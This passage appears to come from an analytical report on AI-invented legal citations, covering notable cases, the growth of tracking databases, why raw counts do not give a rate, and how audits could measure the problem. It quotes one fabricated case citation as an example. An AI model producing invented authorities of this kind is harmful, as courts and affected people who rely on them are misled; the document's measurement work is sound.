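The figure for Neill-Fraser covers the period from the broader condition of May 2025 to the board's withdrawal in August 2026. It is a minimum because the news reports don't give a date for the secretary's document. If the board already had the document in December 2024, the false cases stood for 20 months.

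A false citation lasts until it reaches somebody who has a reason to look it up, so the differences in time have little to do with how hard the citations were to check. In England, the boy's lawyers needed at most eight days once they had the document, which had been in CPS files for 169 days. In GR's case, the associates looked for the sources within a week of receiving them. In an ordinary court case, somebody usually checks soon because the other side gets a copy. Inside a public body, the first person with a reason to check may be a lawyer for the person affected, months after the decision took effect, and many of those affected have no lawyer.

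Colleagues did not catch the false citations. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the English decision and the Tasmanian board adopted the secretary's reasons, much as the prosecution in GR's case approved the defence's draft. They may have read the argument closely without looking up any of the cases it cited.

The harm also depended on what the recipient could do without a hearing. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons in public. The parole board restricted what Neill-Fraser could say without first giving her a fair hearing, and she had to obey the restriction while she fought it in court.

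### The main counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known worldwide database of these cases. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The total rose from 212 in July 2025, the month before GR's hearing, to 1,545 in early June 2026.

The running total therefore grew sevenfold in about eleven months. Counting from the *Mata* decision of June 2023, the first 212 entries took about 25 months, or roughly eight a month. The next 1,333 were added at about 120 a month, a fourteenfold increase. Some of them were older decisions that Charlotin learned of late, so the number of decisions courts issued each month may not have risen as steeply, but late additions are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

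The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession collected official records in which a court, tribunal or similar body noted suspected or confirmed use of generative AI, whether or not anyone had misused it. It found 520 cases in ten jurisdictions, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, from January 2023 to the end of September 2025. This is more than twice Charlotin's total of July 2025, although it covers fewer countries. The extra two months account for part of the gap, and the Centre's broader definition probably accounts for much of the rest.

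Lee (2026) announced the hundredth entry in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* on 28 October 2026, and the English prosecutor's case became the 101st. Lee's list includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false citations. A Canadian count included 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, or about four a month.

| Count | Area | Period or date | Total |
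|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Worldwide | July 2025 | 212 |
| Charlotin | Worldwide | Early June 2026 | 1,545 |
| UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession | Ten jurisdictions | January 2023 to September 2025 | 520 |
| Canadian count | Canada | January 2024 to 10 March 2026 | 111 |
| Lee | United Kingdom | Early November 2026 | 101 |

These totals can't be added together because one decision may appear in several of them. Comparing countries is also risky. Canada has about 41 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, so the Canadian count is 2.7 decisions per million people and the British count is 1.5, even though the British list runs almost eight months longer. Canadians may file more false citations, but it is equally possible that Canadian tribunals publish more of their decisions or that the two counts define a case differently.

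Which of the cases in this section count depends on the definition used. The English judgment doesn't mention AI, so the UNSW test, applied strictly, would exclude it, while Lee's test would include it. Neill-Fraser's case might not belong on a list of false citations submitted to courts, because the secretary wrote his document for a parole board. GR's case is usually a single entry, although the defence sent the court two false documents and the prosecution had endorsed the first.

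### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people in these counts represented themselves, as did those in more than 78% of UNSW's Australian cases. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the errors of 2026 came mostly from people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

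In a typical example from the Supreme Court of Tasmania, a disabled motorist who had missed a 21-day deadline for seeking a review cited "Tait v State of Tasmania [2022] TASSX 34" to argue that costs should be related to the seriousness of an offence. The case is invented, and the court code apparently is too, since the court uses TASSC. Pulse Tasmania reported that the Chief Justice refused his request because he had not adequately explained the delay, but was particularly concerned about his use of AI.

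The split does not show that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers, or even more likely to file a false citation, because it does not account for how many documents each group files. Suppose that people representing themselves file 78% of false citations and that courts catch both groups equally often. If they filed half of all documents, their rate of false citations would be about three and a half times the lawyers' rate. If they filed 80%, their rate would be slightly lower than the lawyers'. Their true share of documents varies widely between courts, from high in many tribunals to very low in murder trials.

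Courts also probably catch false citations less often when lawyers file them than when people representing themselves do. Someone without a lawyer is often up against a government department or a company that has one, and that lawyer has good reason to check the citations. When both sides have law firms, one firm can call the other about a missing case and get a corrected document before a judge sees the error, so the error never reaches a database. Lawyers' share of the published cases may therefore understate their share of the false citations.

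Cases involving lawyers are a minority, but they deserve attention because lawyers' errors are harder to excuse and possibly more dangerous. A judge will expect mistakes in an argument written by a self-represented litigant, but an invented case is more believable in a document from a King's Counsel, especially if the prosecution has agreed to it.

### Why a total is not a rate

Nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI, so the rate of false citations in them can't be calculated. Lawyers rarely have to disclose that they used AI, and many people use it without noticing, as the English prosecutor may have done if she read the summary at the top of a search page. The regulator surveyed Victorian lawyers about whether they used AI, but the results don't give the number of documents and don't cover people representing themselves.

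The numerator has problems of its own. A false citation enters a database only if someone catches it, a court mentions it in a decision, the decision becomes public and the compiler hears of it. The number of entries is roughly the product of five quantities:

entries = documents filed × share prepared with AI × share of those with a false citation × share caught × share of those that reach the database

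Only the left side is known. Here is how misleading it can be, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share prepared with AI | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Documents with a false citation | 200 | 200 |
| Share caught | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those that reach the database | 50% | 70% |
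| New database entries | 10 | 42 |

In this example, the number of entries quadruples while the number of false documents stays the same and the error rate among AI users halves. With other figures, the number of entries could fall while the problem got worse.

Detection and reporting have probably both grown. After *Mata*, and in Victoria after GR's case, judges' staff and opposing lawyers knew that AI might have invented a case they could not find. Before 2023 they would more likely have assumed a typing error. Judges have also had more reason to mention false citations in their published judgments, since appeal courts and practice notes now treat them as serious. The databases are better known too, so more people send their compilers new examples.

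Unrecorded cases could still outnumber the recorded ones. Lee told The Guardian that the known British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because lower courts never publish many of their decisions. He is well placed to judge, but nobody has measured the total. False citations can also go unrecorded in agreed documents and in cases that settle, where a false citation in a letter or early filing may influence the settlement without any judge reading it. GR's case would not have been in any database if the associates had not looked for the sources.

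Some listed cases, however, may not involve AI. A judge may suspect AI because a case can't be found, when the lawyer has simply copied a reference wrongly, as people did long before ChatGPT. A wholly invented judgment with a plausible name, court and number is much better evidence of AI than a wrong page reference. Lists that mix confirmed and suspected cases are useful for spotting patterns, but their totals include some cases in which nobody has proved an AI hallucination.

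The counts still set a minimum for the number of recorded incidents, show that the problem reaches appeal courts, tribunals and prosecutors, and let researchers compare how judges respond. The increase in Charlotin's database is also so large that better reporting is unlikely to explain all of it.

### What data would give a rate

The most direct way to measure how often court filings contain false citations is to audit a random sample, which would also help test whether the new rules work. The sample would need to be large because false citations are probably uncommon. If a court checked 1,000 documents and found invented authorities in 10, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% after a new rule, the court would need about 4,700 documents from before the rule and as many from after it.

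At eight each, that is about 75,000 citations, too many to look up by hand. An automated checker like the one Liu and colleagues tested would make the task more realistic, because it could screen the sample and leave only the flagged citations to a librarian. A person would still need to read a smaller sample to find subtler errors, such as a real case that does not support the point it is cited for.

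An audit of past filings would also show how many errors courts miss. If auditors found 20 documents with false citations and judges had noticed only four, the estimated detection rate would be 20%. A researcher could then divide the number of recorded cases by that rate to estimate the true total, at least for the same court and period.

To separate AI errors from ordinary human ones, auditors could include documents from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The rate of invented cases in those documents would be the human baseline, and any increase above it would be a fair estimate of what AI has added. Auditors would not have to decide who used AI in each document, but they also would not learn the error rate among AI-assisted documents. For that, someone would have to establish how each document was written. The Supreme Court of Victoria could do this for a sample, because its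 practice note requires people to be ready to identify the AI-written parts of a document when asked.

Comparing two lists of the same country's cases takes less work. If one list had 100 cases, another had 80 and 60 appeared on both, the second list would include 60% of the first. If it also included 60% of all the cases, the total would be 80 ÷ 0.6, or about 133, including about 13 that neither compiler found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the lists are independent, and the estimate will be too low if the compilers read each other's work. It also can't reveal errors that no court noticed, because both lists draw on published decisions.

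An audit would need separate samples for lawyers and people representing themselves, and for different kinds of court, because an average across murder trials and employment tribunals would not describe either accurately. Decisions made outside the courts need their own audit. Tasmania's review of parole decisions could be the first useful one if the reviewers look up every authority in the board's documents, including documents in which nobody suspects AI was used, and publish both the number they checked and the number that were false.
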